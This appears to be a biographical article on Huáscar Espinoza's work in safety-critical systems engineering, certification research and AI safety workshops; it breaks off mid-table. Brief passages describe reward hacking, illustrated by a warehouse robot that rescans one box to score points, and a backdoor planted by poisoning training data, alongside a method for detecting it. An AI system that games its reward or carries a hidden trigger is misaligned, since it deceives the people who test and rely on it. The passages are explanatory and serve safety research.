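# Huáscar Espinoza: from safety-critical systems engineering to AI safety workshops

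## Doctoral research on real-time embedded systems, to 2009

Huáscar Espinoza is an engineer and computer scientist who has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems. Until 2009, Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, the digital-technology institute of France's atomic energy commission, researching models of the computers inside devices such as cars. From about 2010 to 2017, Espinoza led projects on safety certification at Tecnalia, a research centre in Spain, then returned to CEA LIST and started a series of workshops on AI safety there in 2018. By early 2022, Espinoza had moved to what is now the Chips Joint Undertaking, an EU body through which the European Commission, member states and industry fund research together.

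### Safety-critical systems and the use of models

A safety-critical system, such as a car's brakes or a railway signal, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Many such systems contain a real-time embedded system, a computer that is built into a device and must respond within fixed time limits. An answer that comes too late is a failure even if it is correct, as when a brake controller works out the right pressure after the wheel has locked. Average speed therefore matters little, and engineers need to know the longest time a response can ever take. Testing may never show it, because the worst case can depend on several events happening at the same moment.

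Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers often present this as an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case for a brake controller might include the claim that the controller always reacts in time, with a timing calculation and test records as evidence. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or assessor that the system meets a safety standard.

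Engineers can produce some of this evidence before the system exists. In a doctoral thesis on timing analysis, Yassine Ouhammou points out that wrong early design choices raise the cost of software, and that developers often discover them only after writing the code. One response is model-based engineering, in which engineers design and check a system through structured models before and while they build it. In *MARTE Tutorial*, Espinoza, Gérard and colleagues (2007) took their criteria for a useful model from Bran Selic, a modelling specialist at Malina Software in Canada. Among other things, the model has to represent the system faithfully, help engineers answer questions about it, and cost much less to build and study than the system itself.

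### The doctorate

Espinoza holds a PhD in computer science from the University of Évry, near Paris, according to *Welcome Huáscar Espinoza, our new Project Coordinator*, a notice from RobMoSys, a robotics project that Espinoza later coordinated. The thesis, judging by its title, is about an integrated, model-based framework for specifying and analysing the non-functional properties of real-time systems, such as their response times. Ouhammou dates it to 2007 and lists both Évry and CEA LIST as its institutions, but names no supervisor. The short biography from the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, also begins with the doctorate, and Espinoza's first degree remains unidentified.

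AlBan, the EU's programme of high-level scholarships for Latin America, supported Espinoza's research. *A General Structure for the Analysis Framework of the UML MARTE Profile*, a 2005 paper by Espinoza, Hubert Dubois, Sébastien Gérard and Julio Medina, acknowledges the grant. Dubois and Gérard worked at CEA LIST. Medina, of the University of Cantabria in Spain, had helped to develop models for MAST, a set of tools for checking the timing of real-time systems.

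The paper deals with the problem named in the thesis title. A non-functional property is a measurable quality of how a system runs, such as response time, memory use or power consumption. Designers were already drawing their software in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for software designs, and analysts had mathematical methods for predicting whether the software would be fast enough. But plain UML offered little support for recording the numbers those methods needed.

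### What a timing analysis works out

The example in the paper is a speed regulator, which holds a car at the speed the driver has selected. Two parts of its software run concurrently. SpeedGatherer updates the speed data, RegulatorManager regulates the speed, and both need access to the same stored data. If they run on one processor, one will sometimes have to wait for the other. Schedulability analysis predicts mathematically whether a set of software tasks will meet all its timing constraints despite these waits.

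A small illustration, with numbers that do not come from the paper, shows the method. Task A needs 2 ms of processor time every 5 ms and has priority, so that it interrupts task B whenever it is ready. Task B needs 4 ms every 10 ms, and each run must finish before the next one is due. The worst moment for B is when both tasks become ready together. B's response time R is then its own 4 ms plus 2 ms for every run of A that starts before B has finished:

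R = 4 + ⌈R/5⌉ × 2

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". R appears on both sides of the equation, so the analyst starts with a guess and recalculates until the answer stops changing. A guess of 4 ms allows one run of A and gives 6 ms. In 6 ms A can start a second run, which gives 8 ms, and trying 8 ms gives 8 ms again. On a timeline, A runs for the first 2 ms, B for the next 3, and A again from 5 to 7. B then runs its last millisecond and finishes at 8, 2 ms before the deadline.

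If A needs 3 ms, B finishes at exactly 10 ms. If A needs 4 ms, B misses its deadline because A takes 8 of the first 10 ms and leaves B only 2 of the 4 it needs. This way of finding response times goes back to a 1986 paper by Mathai Joseph and Paritosh Pandya. The simple form above assumes that the tasks share only the processor, but in the speed regulator they also share the speed data. If A has to wait while B is using that data, the analyst must add the wait to A's response time.

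### A simple notation and a flexible one

The calculation is easy once the numbers are known. Espinoza and co-authors studied where to put these numbers in a UML model, and in what form, so that a tool could find them. UML can be extended with profiles, which add specialised labels to the elements of a diagram and attach values to those labels. The Object Management Group (OMG), the consortium that maintains UML, had already adopted two profiles relevant to the problem.

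The UML Profile for Schedulability, Performance and Time (SPT) was the more direct. To describe the updating of the speed data, a designer labels the starting event as a trigger and states how often it occurs. The designer then labels the chain of actions that follows as a response, gives it a deadline, and gives each action its worst-case execution time. If a value is still unknown, the designer writes a variable such as $R1, and the analysis tool later returns the result to the model. Espinoza and colleagues found this style very simple for users, but SPT mostly tied the properties to the labels themselves, which made it hard to add a new property or a new kind of analysis.

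The other profile, for Quality of Service and Fault Tolerance (QoS & FT), kept properties in a separate library that each field could extend. This made it flexible but laborious to use. Someone first had to define a catalogue of properties for the field. For each application, the designer then had to derive a second model from the catalogue, if only to fix the units, and annotate the drawing with formal constraints, for which the profile offered three methods. Even then, an analysis tool could not easily use the result, because the profile had no labels for concepts such as triggers and responses. The model would include the speed regulator's deadline, for example, but would not mark which task it belonged to.

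The authors' proposal kept the library and cut the labour. Designers would write units straight into the values, as in SPT, which removed the need for a separate model of each application, and they would use one annotation method in place of three. To supply the missing labels the authors defined a common vocabulary for analysis in four views:

- the workload, meaning the jobs that events or timers set off
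- the behaviour, meaning the chain of actions each job consists of
- the allocation of those actions to threads and processors
- the platform, meaning the computing resources themselves

Labels in these views would carry only general properties such as latency or efficiency, and a catalogue for each kind of analysis would supply the details. For example, a schedulability analysis needs a yes-or-no value for whether a set of tasks is schedulable, but a performance analysis does not. Someone could add a new technique by writing a new catalogue, without changing the profile.

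The authors redrew part of the speed regulator in the new style, with one sequence of actions for maintaining the speed and another for updating it. They left out complete modelling and analysis examples, and called the work "a first reflection" that needed more research to validate it. OMG had partly determined what they combined, because its call for a successor to SPT, issued early in 2005, required compliance with the QoS & FT profile.

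### The MARTE standard

That successor was MARTE (Modeling and Analysis of Real-Time and Embedded systems), a standard extension of UML. A consortium of twenty organisations, including CEA LIST, Thales, IBM, Lockheed Martin and the University of Cantabria, wrote the proposal, and OMG adopted it in June 2007 (Gérard and Selic, *The UML – MARTE Standardized Profile*, 2008). The adopted text was in effect a beta version that tool makers still had to try out.

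A MARTE annotation can record a value with its unit and source. In one example from OMG's *MARTE Tutorial* (2007), a task has the deadline (5.5, ms, req), where "req" means that the figure is a requirement. Another example gives a response time as (47, ms, calc), where "calc" means that the figure was calculated. An annotation can also state a precision and a statistical measure, such as a mean. Espinoza, Cancila and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in Combining SysML and MARTE for Model-Based Design of Embedded Systems*, described a latency that is a duration in milliseconds, accurate to 0.01, and the mean of simulated runs. Because the annotation has a fixed syntax, tools can read these details, which an engineer might otherwise have left in a comment.

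The source entry matters because a timing check compares values from different sources. In the illustration above, it would compare task B's response time, (8, ms, calc), with its deadline, (10, ms, req). If a designer had typed only 8 ms into the model, a reader could not tell whether it was a hoped-for value, a measurement or a proven bound. MARTE also allows conditional constraints. One in OMG's slides sets a processor's clock to 60 MHz when its utilisation exceeds 90% and to 20 MHz otherwise.

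MARTE relies on separate tools for analysis. Gérard and Selic described how a converter turns the annotated drawing into the input format of an existing analysis tool, and how a second converter can put the tool's results back into the drawing. The designer still has to choose a suitable analysis technique, and the results can be no more accurate than the execution times supplied.

Espinoza's contribution to MARTE is hard to separate from that of colleagues. The Eclipse Foundation credits Espinoza with contributions to OMG's committees for MARTE and for SysML, a related language. Espinoza prepared the 2007 tutorial with a team from CEA LIST, Thales and the French computer science institute INRIA. A year earlier, Espinoza, Medina, Dubois, Gérard and François Terrier had a paper on a UML standard for schedulability analysis in the programme of *MARTES 2006 at MoDELS 2006 in Genoa, Italy* (2006),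 a workshop at an international modelling conference. The tutorial's slides on non-functional properties do, however, repeat the 2005 diagnosis that SPT was simple but inflexible and QoS & FT flexible but complex, and they present MARTE's scheme as a selection from both.

### Combining SysML and MARTE

MARTE describes only part of a car or an aircraft. SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, is another UML profile, for whole systems that may include machinery, people and procedures as well as computers. Its basic unit is the block, which can stand for a mechanical part as well as a program. SysML also lets engineers trace each requirement to the parts that satisfy it. In 2009 Espinoza, Daniela Cancila, Selic and Gérard asked whether engineers could use MARTE and SysML in one model.

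They found little conflict when the two languages were used for different parts or stages of a design, such as SysML for the mechanical design and MARTE for the software, or SysML for the early overview and MARTE for the detail. Problems arose when both were applied to the same element, because they declared quantities differently. MARTE stored the factors for converting between units, but SysML did not, so a tool maker had to program the conversion from millimetres to metres by hand. SysML included physical dimensions, such as length or mass, which MARTE lacked, but it did not define them precisely enough for a tool to check that the two sides of an equation matched.

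Another difficulty is that engineers from different fields see the same system differently. An electronics engineer sees a hierarchy of processors with software inside them, while a software engineer sees an application at the top, an operating system below it and hardware at the bottom. Someone has to decide which hierarchy the shared model follows. Espinoza and colleagues still judged the two languages highly complementary, and urged the committees responsible for them to align the overlapping parts. They based this on a feature-by-feature comparison and a look at projects that had begun to use both languages, but did not measure whether engineers who combined them made fewer mistakes.

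From 2009 Espinoza co-organised ACES-MB, a workshop on the model-based architecting and construction of embedded systems, held alongside the MoDELS modelling conference. Espinoza signed its reports for 2009, 2010 and 2011 with Stefan Van Baelen, Thomas Weigert, Ileana Ober and Iulian Ober, and Gérard joined them for the last two, according to *Huáscar Espinoza* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. At the 2009 workshop Cancila, Terrier, Espinoza and four others presented SOPHIA, a modelling language for safety engineering. Their paper is the first in dblp's list for Espinoza with the word "safety" in its title.

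## Safety certification research at Tecnalia, about 2010 to 2017

By the end of 2011, Espinoza had moved from CEA LIST to Tecnalia and switched from timing analysis to the cost of certification. The exact date of the move is unclear, but Espinoza was still publishing with CEA LIST colleagues in 2009, and a workshop paper from late November 2011 lists Tecnalia as Espinoza's institution. According to the Eclipse Foundation, Espinoza led Tecnalia's research group for cyber-security and safety and coordinated the EU projects OPENCOSS and AMASS.

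### The cost of certifying again

*Challenges for an open and evolutionary approach to safety assurance and certification*, a workshop paper by Espinoza, Ruiz and colleagues (2011), sets out the problem that occupied the group for the following years. It describes how developers usually gathered safety evidence for a product as a whole, so if they later changed the product, they had to regenerate all the evidence. They also had to repeat the full certification process to move a product to another industry. A computer certified for trains, for example, had to be certified again as a new product before it could be used in aircraft, because aviation has its own standards.

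Espinoza wrote the paper with Alejandra Ruiz, Mehrdad Sabetzadeh and Paolo Panaroni. They called for a certification framework that the avionics, railway and car industries could share, so that approval in one industry would count for more in another. They also wanted developers to build up evidence for each component separately, so that changing one would leave the evidence for the others usable.

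OPENCOSS was the EU project meant to achieve this. Four of its 17 partners were academic and the other 13 were companies, including manufacturers, safety assessors and certification authorities. The partners planned to define a common certification language "by unifying the requirements and terminology of different industries", according to *Open Platform for EvolutioNary Certification Of Safety-critical Systems*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database. They also planned to build open-source software for managing the evidence.

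Unifying the terminology was the hard part. In the talk *The role of the safety-case lexicon in cross-domain translation*, Attwood (2013), a project member from the University of York, compared the meaning of "hazard" in two standards. The US military standard 882D defines it as any condition that can cause injury, damage or loss, while ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, limits it to potential sources of harm that come from a malfunction. An engineer who moved a list of hazards from one standard to the other could therefore include items that do not belong there. Attwood thought a true common language for safety was "a very long way off", for political as well as technical reasons. The partners settled for a small set of general concepts, with a separate vocabulary for each standard and explicit links between the vocabularies.

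### Turning a standard into a model

The general concepts form a metamodel, a template that fixes what kinds of entry a model can contain and how they can connect. de la Vara, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Based Specification of Safety Compliance Needs for Critical Systems*, published the full version, with Espinoza among the eight authors. The lead author, Jose Luis de la Vara of Carlos III University of Madrid, became one of Espinoza's most frequent collaborators. A safety standard can run to hundreds of pages and thousands of criteria, often ambiguous ones, and the metamodel gives engineers a way to write down how they have read it. They work in four steps:

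1. They sort the content of the standard into requirements to fulfil, activities to carry out and artefacts to produce, such as a test report. They also record roles and techniques, and link the entries. The activity "software design", for example, produces a design specification.
2. They record how strongly each entry applies at each level of risk. In the authors' model of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, computer-aided design tools are "recommended" at safety level 2 and "highly recommended" at level 3.
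3. For a particular project, they select and adapt the entries that apply. This selection is the project's baseline. A company that only tests software, for instance, can leave out most of the design activities.
4. They link each item the project produces to the baseline entry it satisfies. A link can be incomplete, with a written justification, and the engineers can also record that no link exists.

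The fourth step lets an assessor check compliance entry by entry. If a baseline requirement has no link, the project still has to provide evidence for it.

The researchers tested whether the template could represent real standards by modelling seven of them in whole or in part and examining 30 more, from 11 industries. The largest model, of the railway software standard EN 50128, had 2,556 entries and links. The researchers revised the template when something in a standard did not fit. About 50 practitioners commented during the work.

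The evidence that the models help engineers is weaker. Four practitioners, all from project partners, filled in a questionnaire after a training session of about two and a half hours. They mostly agreed that the models made a standard easier to grasp, but the median answer was below "agree" on whether the models were easy to understand, and on whether they were easier to understand than the text of the standard. de la Vara and colleagues suspected that the respondents were rating the software rather than the models, and acknowledged that four people were too few for strong conclusions. They also accepted that two engineers might model the same standard differently. In their view, the benefit was that a supplier and an assessor could see an interpretation and agree on it before the work began.

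### One test report, two standards

Once two standards are in the same form, engineers can compare them entry by entry. *An Industrial Experience in Cross Domain Assurance Projects* (Ruiz, Larrucea et al., 2015) describes such a comparison, made with Thales Avionics, for a railway execution platform (a computer with its operating system) that was to be used in an aircraft. The platform's documents followed EN 50128, the railway software standard, and had to satisfy DO-178C, the aviation software standard.

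The team, which included Espinoza, first modelled both standards, then compared their entries and recorded each match as full, partial or missing. They combined the requirements in one list that traced each railway objective to its aviation counterparts. They recorded the remaining work as "post-conditions", tasks to finish before the platform was ready for certification. The matches let a software tool generate the corresponding DO-178C records from those of the railway project.

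The table follows an invented test report for the platform through the comparison. The percentages are real shares of all the items Ruiz and colleagues compared.

| Match | Share of items | What the aviation project needs | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.75% | The result of each test | Reuses the report |
| Partial | 53% | The results and an independent check, which the report does not show | Reuses the report and adds the check |
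| Missing | 19.23% | Proof that developers met set conditions before moving from one stage to the next | Produces new evidence |

A subject in one industry's standard may have no match in the other's because the other industry covers it elsewhere. EN 50128, the railway software standard, includes validation and software maintenance, which have no match in DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Aviation engineers validate the aircraft or system as a whole under a different document, and the nearest aviation equivalent to software maintenance is a rule on keeping aircraft airworthy.

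Ruiz and colleagues report savings of 26.95% and 54.4% but don't make clear what each is a percentage of, so it is hard to tell how much work the method saved. They also state that their approach could affect only 41.5% of the total assurance and certification effort, so the 54.4% cannot be a share of the total. If it is a share of the affected part, total effort fell by about 23%. They mention no decision by an aviation authority on the platform, which would have been the strongest test of whether the reused evidence was good enough.

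Two years later the group published the general method in a journal. *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains* (Ruiz, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues, 2017), again co-authored by Espinoza and de la Vara, used the maps between standards to determine which artefacts a team can carry over and the consequences of reusing them. The case study was the same railway platform. The paper concluded that the method can reduce the cost of certification across industries.

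### When the context changes

A serious objection to all of this is that evidence gathered about a component in one setting may not support the same claim in another. Attwood gave the example of a European car maker reusing a monitoring component from US military aircraft. The component was built to check whether the landing gear has come down, and the car maker uses it to detect brakes that have failed to operate. Timing matters more in the car, so an accurate test report that the component raises the alarm within a second might show that it is safe for landing gear but not for brakes, where a second could be far too late.

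The maps show similarities and differences, and an engineer decides whether the evidence still holds. Attwood told the audience that "push-button reuse" of safety arguments is not possible, and she questioned whether it would even be desirable. For reuse in the railway case, the team also required that the development process carry over, the design details be available, and the platform's intended function suit the aircraft.

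Espinoza and Tim Kelly of the University of York supervised Alejandra Ruiz's doctoral thesis at the University of Deusto, *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*. The thesis proposed "assurance contracts", which state what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. For example, a contract for a monitor might guarantee an alarm within a second, provided that sensor readings arrive every tenth of a second. The team that installs the monitor in a car can then see if the guarantee is too weak for brakes, or if the car's sensors are too slow. Ruiz credits Espinoza with suggesting both the work on safety-critical systems and the thesis.

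Contracts cover more than maps between standards, because a contract describes the component and its setting, while a map compares only what two documents require. A full match on a map means that both industries require the same kind of test report, but the railway tests may not have covered the vibration or temperatures of an aircraft. But a contract covers only the assumptions that someone thought to write down, and Ruiz describes identifying them as very laborious.

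### AMASS and OpenCert

The software from OPENCOSS became OpenCert, an open-source tool hosted by the Eclipse Foundation. Espinoza led the OpenCert project. Engineers use the tool to store models of standards, manage evidence, write assurance cases and record compliance. It later became the core of the tools from AMASS, a larger project that built on OPENCOSS and on SafeCer, another EU certification project.

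AMASS ran from April 2016 to March 2019. It cost about €20.3 million, of which the EU contributed about €6.2 million, according to CORDIS's *Architecture-driven, Multi-concern and Seamless Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The EU money came through ECSEL, a joint undertaking for electronics and a predecessor of the body that Espinoza later joined. Cyber-physical systems, such as connected cars, are machines whose computers sense and control physical processes, often over a network.

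About 50 people from 29 partners in eight countries met in Bilbao on 6 and 7 April 2016 to start the project. Espinoza was the project manager and Barbara Gallina of Mälardalen University in Sweden the technical manager, according to GMV's *AMASS*, a notice from one of the partners. The project had four technical aims:

- **Architecture-driven assurance:** to link the safety argument to the model of the system's design, so that engineers can trace a component to the claims and evidence that concern it.
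- **Multi-concern assurance:** to assess safety together with security and other qualities. Encrypting the messages to a brake, for example, makes them harder to forge but may also delay them.
- **Seamless interoperability:** to let design, analysis and certification tools exchange data.
- **Reuse within and across industries:** to continue the work of OPENCOSS, with new help for finding reusable evidence and managing variants of a product.

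For the first aim, the partners extended CHESS, an existing design tool. It supports MARTE, the modelling standard from Espinoza's years at CEA LIST, and works with the timing tool MAST.

The project also aimed to demonstrate the potential to cut assurance and certification effort by 50%, the cost of certifying a product again by 40%, and assurance and certification risks by 35%, and to make certification tools 60% more harmonised and interoperable. The partners tried the tools in 11 case studies, from automated driving features to satellite software. GMV, for instance, led a study of software for an instrument on Sentinel-3, a satellite that observes oceans and land.

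For each goal, the partners chose questions and measures, then compared work done using the new tools with earlier practice. Gallina, de la Vara and Thomas Gruber reported in a 2019 Eclipse Foundation newsletter that the project had met its overall goals. A summary by de la Vara, Parra and colleagues, in *AMASS*, adds that the results varied between case studies, which had different starting points and used different features. Both articles repeat the targets but don't give the measured values for each case. The partners were also assessing tools they had built, and a potential saving in a case study is weaker evidence than lower costs in everyday certification work.

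Alejandra Ruiz took over from Espinoza as project manager before the project ended, though the date of the handover is not public. De la Vara and colleagues name Ruiz as project manager, and *ECSEL JU Project AMASS*, a listing by the electronics industry association AENEAS, gives Ruiz as coordinator and counts 30 partners. *Recent Advances towards the Industrial Application of Model-Driven Engineering for Assurance*, a 2018 conference paper by de la Vara, Ruiz and Espinoza, still lists Espinoza at Tecnalia. It cites web pages consulted at the end of October 2017, so Espinoza probably left after that. The paper also reports that, after years of work on such tools, handling very large models and giving users grounds to trust the tools themselves were still obstacles.

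### Simulating faults in automated driving

OPENCOSS and AMASS dealt mostly with organising and reusing evidence. In 2017 Espinoza also co-authored three papers on a way to produce evidence. dblp lists Garazi Juez as first author of all three, and the other co-authors include Ruiz, Estibaliz Amparan, Ray Lattarulo and Joshué Pérez. Juez also worked on the 2017 method for reusing evidence.

The papers are about fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault to see how a system reacts. In a simulation, they typically run the system with and without the fault and compare the results. For example, they might freeze the position reading that an automated steering function relies on, then measure how far the car drifts and how soon a safety mechanism would have to act. Simulation puts no one at risk, and engineers can use it before the car is built, while the design is still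 cheap to change.

One of the papers, presented at the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, concerns safety and "controllability" in automated driving. In car safety, controllability means how well the driver or others can avoid harm after something goes wrong. It is harder to judge when a computer is driving, because the human driver may need time to notice the fault and take over. The second paper is about assessing automated vehicle functions in simulation, and the third is about Sabotage, a fault injection framework that the team used for early safety assessment. It is unclear from the titles which faults the team simulated, or whether any of the vehicle functions contained a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

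## Starting workshops on AI safety, from 2018

By March 2018 Espinoza was back at CEA LIST, working on model-driven development of embedded and autonomous systems. That month RobMoSys, an EU project on building robot software from parts that come with models, announced Espinoza as its new coordinator. With these models, a developer could check that one company's navigation software, for example, fits with another's arm control before combining them. The fault injection work from Tecnalia was also extended to robots. dblp lists a 2019 paper about using it to assess robot designs, again with Garazi Juez Uriagereka as first author and Espinoza as a co-author.

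In the spring of 2018 Espinoza was also organising the first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE). It was due to take place on 18 September in Västerås, Sweden, alongside SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. On 5 April, Faria forwarded the call for papers to a mailing list for safety engineers (Faria 2018, *WAISE 2018*). In a covering letter, the organisers asked members of the programme committee to send questions to Espinoza.

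### The argument for WAISE

In the call, the organisers argued that safety engineering and the law both needed revision because developers were building machines in a new way. Self-driving cars, care robots and some factory robots work close to people, in surroundings that keep changing. To cope with this, developers were turning to machine learning in place of system modelling and programming. The learned components contain statistical models that people struggle to understand. The machines were also acting more autonomously, which left people with less control over them.

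A pedestrian detector shows why this was a problem for the methods Espinoza had worked on at Tecnalia. For a brake controller, engineers write the requirements, design software to meet them, and link each test to the requirement it covers. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train the detector on thousands of labelled pictures. If it misses someone pushing a bicycle at dusk, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can still use timing analysis to show that the detector answers within 50 ms, but this analysis can't show whether the answer is right.

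The organisers considered the combination of opacity and autonomy particularly hard to deal with. A system with both has no supervisor who might catch its mistakes and no written rules that engineers could examine beforehand.

They proposed bringing together the separate fields working on AI safety, which ranged from moral philosophy to practical engineering, because they thought safe machines required both. They gave no accident data or case studies to support this view, but an invitation to submit papers usually doesn't include them.

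### Topics and people

The call listed 29 topics. Some came from Espinoza's earlier field, such as model-based engineering, safety standards and certification. Others came from AI research, including all five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot that learns to carry boxes around a warehouse can illustrate them:

- **Negative side effects:** The robot knocks over a shelf on its way, because its goal mentions only the delivery.
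- **Reward hacking:** The robot earns a point for every box it scans, so it scans the same box again and again.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot has to try new manoeuvres in order to learn, but some of them could injure a worker.
- **Distributional shift:** The robot learned in a bright warehouse and now works in a dim one.
- **Scalable oversight:** The supervisor has time to check only a few of the robot's thousands of deliveries.

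Distributional shift resembles a car maker's reuse of a landing-gear monitor for brakes, because evidence from one setting may not hold in another. But the car maker knows the setting has changed, whereas a robot's surroundings can change without anyone noticing. Reward hacking is further from traditional safety engineering, because a conventional brake controller doesn't search for ways to raise a score.

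The call also invited papers on weapons, algorithmic bias, legal liability and value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

Espinoza's co-organisers were Orlando Avila-García of the IT company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. Espinoza had already worked on certification with Tim Kelly and Katrina Attwood, who were also at York.

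The six members of the steering committee also came from different fields. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Mark Nitzberg worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville writes about whether people could control highly capable AI. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University specialises in the safety of self-driving cars. The other two were Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University, and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA and the DATAIA Institute. It is unclear how much they all shaped the programme.

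### SafeAI and AISafety

WAISE met at a conference for safety specialists. In 2019 Espinoza and a largely new group of colleagues started two more workshops at major conferences for AI researchers.

The first, SafeAI, took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 as part of the AAAI conference. Espinoza edited the proceedings with four others:

- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge
- Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool
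- José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València
- Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin

*Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) includes a session on automated driving next to one that covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-organised the workshop, reported in its notice *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) that authors presented 22 papers.

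A team from IBM Research won the prize for best paper with a method for detecting backdoors in neural networks. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with the training data. For example, the attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limits. The trained network recognises ordinary stop signs, so it passes normal tests, but it misreads any stop sign with the sticker.

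The IBM team looked for the tampering in the network's internal activity for all the training pictures with the same label. The network gives real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs the same answer for different reasons, so the activity they produce tends to form two clusters. An engineer can then inspect the suspicious cluster. The method requires access to the training data, which a company that buys a finished network may not have.

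The talks were just as varied. Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London spoke about reachability analysis for systems that contain neural networks, which works out which states a system could get into so that engineers can check whether any are dangerous. Engineers use it to look for the worst case, as with the timing analysis in Espinoza's doctoral research. Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova gave a keynote on "ethically bounded" AI, and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke about adversarial robustness, or how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it.

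AISafety followed in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019, at the IJCAI conference. Huang, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh again edited the proceedings with Espinoza. The other editors were Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Freddy Lecue of Thales, Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) again combined engineering with ethics, with one session on autonomous vehicles and another on value alignment, ethics and bias.

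John McDermid, a safety engineering specialist at York, joined the editors of both series in 2020. The same eight people edited every volume in 2020 and 2021, and Gabriel Pedroza joined them for AISafety 2021.

### How the workshops ran

The workshops set aside time for criticism. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) describes sessions in which each author spoke for ten minutes. A discussant then critically reviewed all the papers in the session, and everyone joined a chaired debate. This gave engineers and AI researchers a reason to engage with each other's work, which they might not have done if each paper had only a few minutes for questions.

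SafeAI 2021 received 44 submissions. The committee accepted 13 as full papers, along with 11 posters and a talk. At least two people reviewed each submission, knowing who had written it.

One full paper, by Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks, was about how useful test coverage measures are for neural networks. In ordinary software, coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run, and code that no test has run may contain a fault. In many neural networks, processing a single picture runs practically all of the code, so full coverage reveals very little. Researchers have proposed other measures, such as the share of artificial neurons that the tests activate. An assessor used to software standards has to judge whether a high score on such a measure is evidence of safety.

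Another paper, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, was about agents that can modify themselves but have limited reasoning ability. Espinoza and colleagues wanted the workshop to cover both systems built for one application and more general ones, and to connect short-term with long-term concerns.

### The AI Safety Landscape

When these fields came together, people could mean different things by the same word. A machine-learning researcher may call an image classifier robust if tiny changes to the pixels don't change its answer, while a car engineer may expect a robust one to cope with fog and a dirty lens. Espinoza had met the same problem in OPENCOSS, where the car industry and the US military defined "hazard" differently.

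The eight editors of SafeAI 2021 had already started a joint project to deal with this. In a set of slides called *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called for more agreement on terms and proposed a map of the field's knowledge. It would show the subfields of AI safety and outline the needs, challenges, practices and gaps. They hoped it could grow into a body of knowledge, an agreed account of what practitioners in a field should know.

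Others had already begun similar work. The Future of Life Institute had mapped the landscape of AI safety research, and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, based at York, was compiling a body of knowledge. DeepMind had divided the field into specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (making sure it withstands disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). Espinoza and colleagues planned to coordinate with all three.

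The group first met at IJCAI in August 2019 to seek preliminary agreement on the field's scope and main categories. It met again at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before that year's SafeAI workshop in New York. By then the participants were considering an interactive online tool with different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and the public, but had not decided whether it should be a wiki.

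Participants noticed that policy and governance were missing from the draft categories, and asked whether ethics should have its own category. They also discussed whether to build on existing classifications or start from scratch.

#### Whether to include AGI

They also disagreed about including AGI. One argument in favour was that some of its safety problems, such as value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in existing systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical and some of its problems would not appear in practice until much more powerful systems existed, so safety engineers and regulators might have little use for work on them in the near term. Espinoza and colleagues did not report a decision. They recorded the arguments without names, so Espinoza's own position is not known.

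The two positions can be reconciled fairly easily, because the argument for including AGI is based on the problems it shares with existing systems, and the argument against is based on the problems it doesn't share. A map could include both kinds and mark which ones matter now. Deciding who the map is for is harder. A researcher may want to see problems years before they arise, but a regulator who has to approve a car needs to know what to check this year. Separate entry points could have served both, but the map would have been larger and taken more work to write and keep up to date.

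#### What came of the project

After the second meeting, the group had offers of help from people at more than a dozen organisations. It expected major contributions from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, the York programme and DEEL, a French and Canadian project on dependable machine learning. Within a couple of months, it planned to publish a specification setting out the landscape's form and categories and how to govern and sustain it. The next meeting was to be at IJCAI 2020 in Japan.

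The Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS) existed by October 2021. The directory entry *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021) describes its purpose as developing an online, interactive knowledge base by consensus, which is close to the plan from February 2020. The knowledge base was to cover terminology, technologies, research gaps and the people working in each area. The entry names no members, and it is unclear how much of the knowledge base CLAIS completed. The project's clearest results are the slides, which include a list of open questions.

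### The handover and later editions

Espinoza was first editor of all six SafeAI and AISafety volumes from 2019 to 2021. Pedroza, then also at CEA LIST, became first editor in 2022, around the time Espinoza changed employer. Espinoza co-edited four more volumes and was listed fifth in each. The order suggests that Pedroza had taken the lead, but it doesn't show how they divided the work.

| Year | SafeAI | AISafety | Espinoza's place among the editors |
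|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Honolulu | Macao | First in both |
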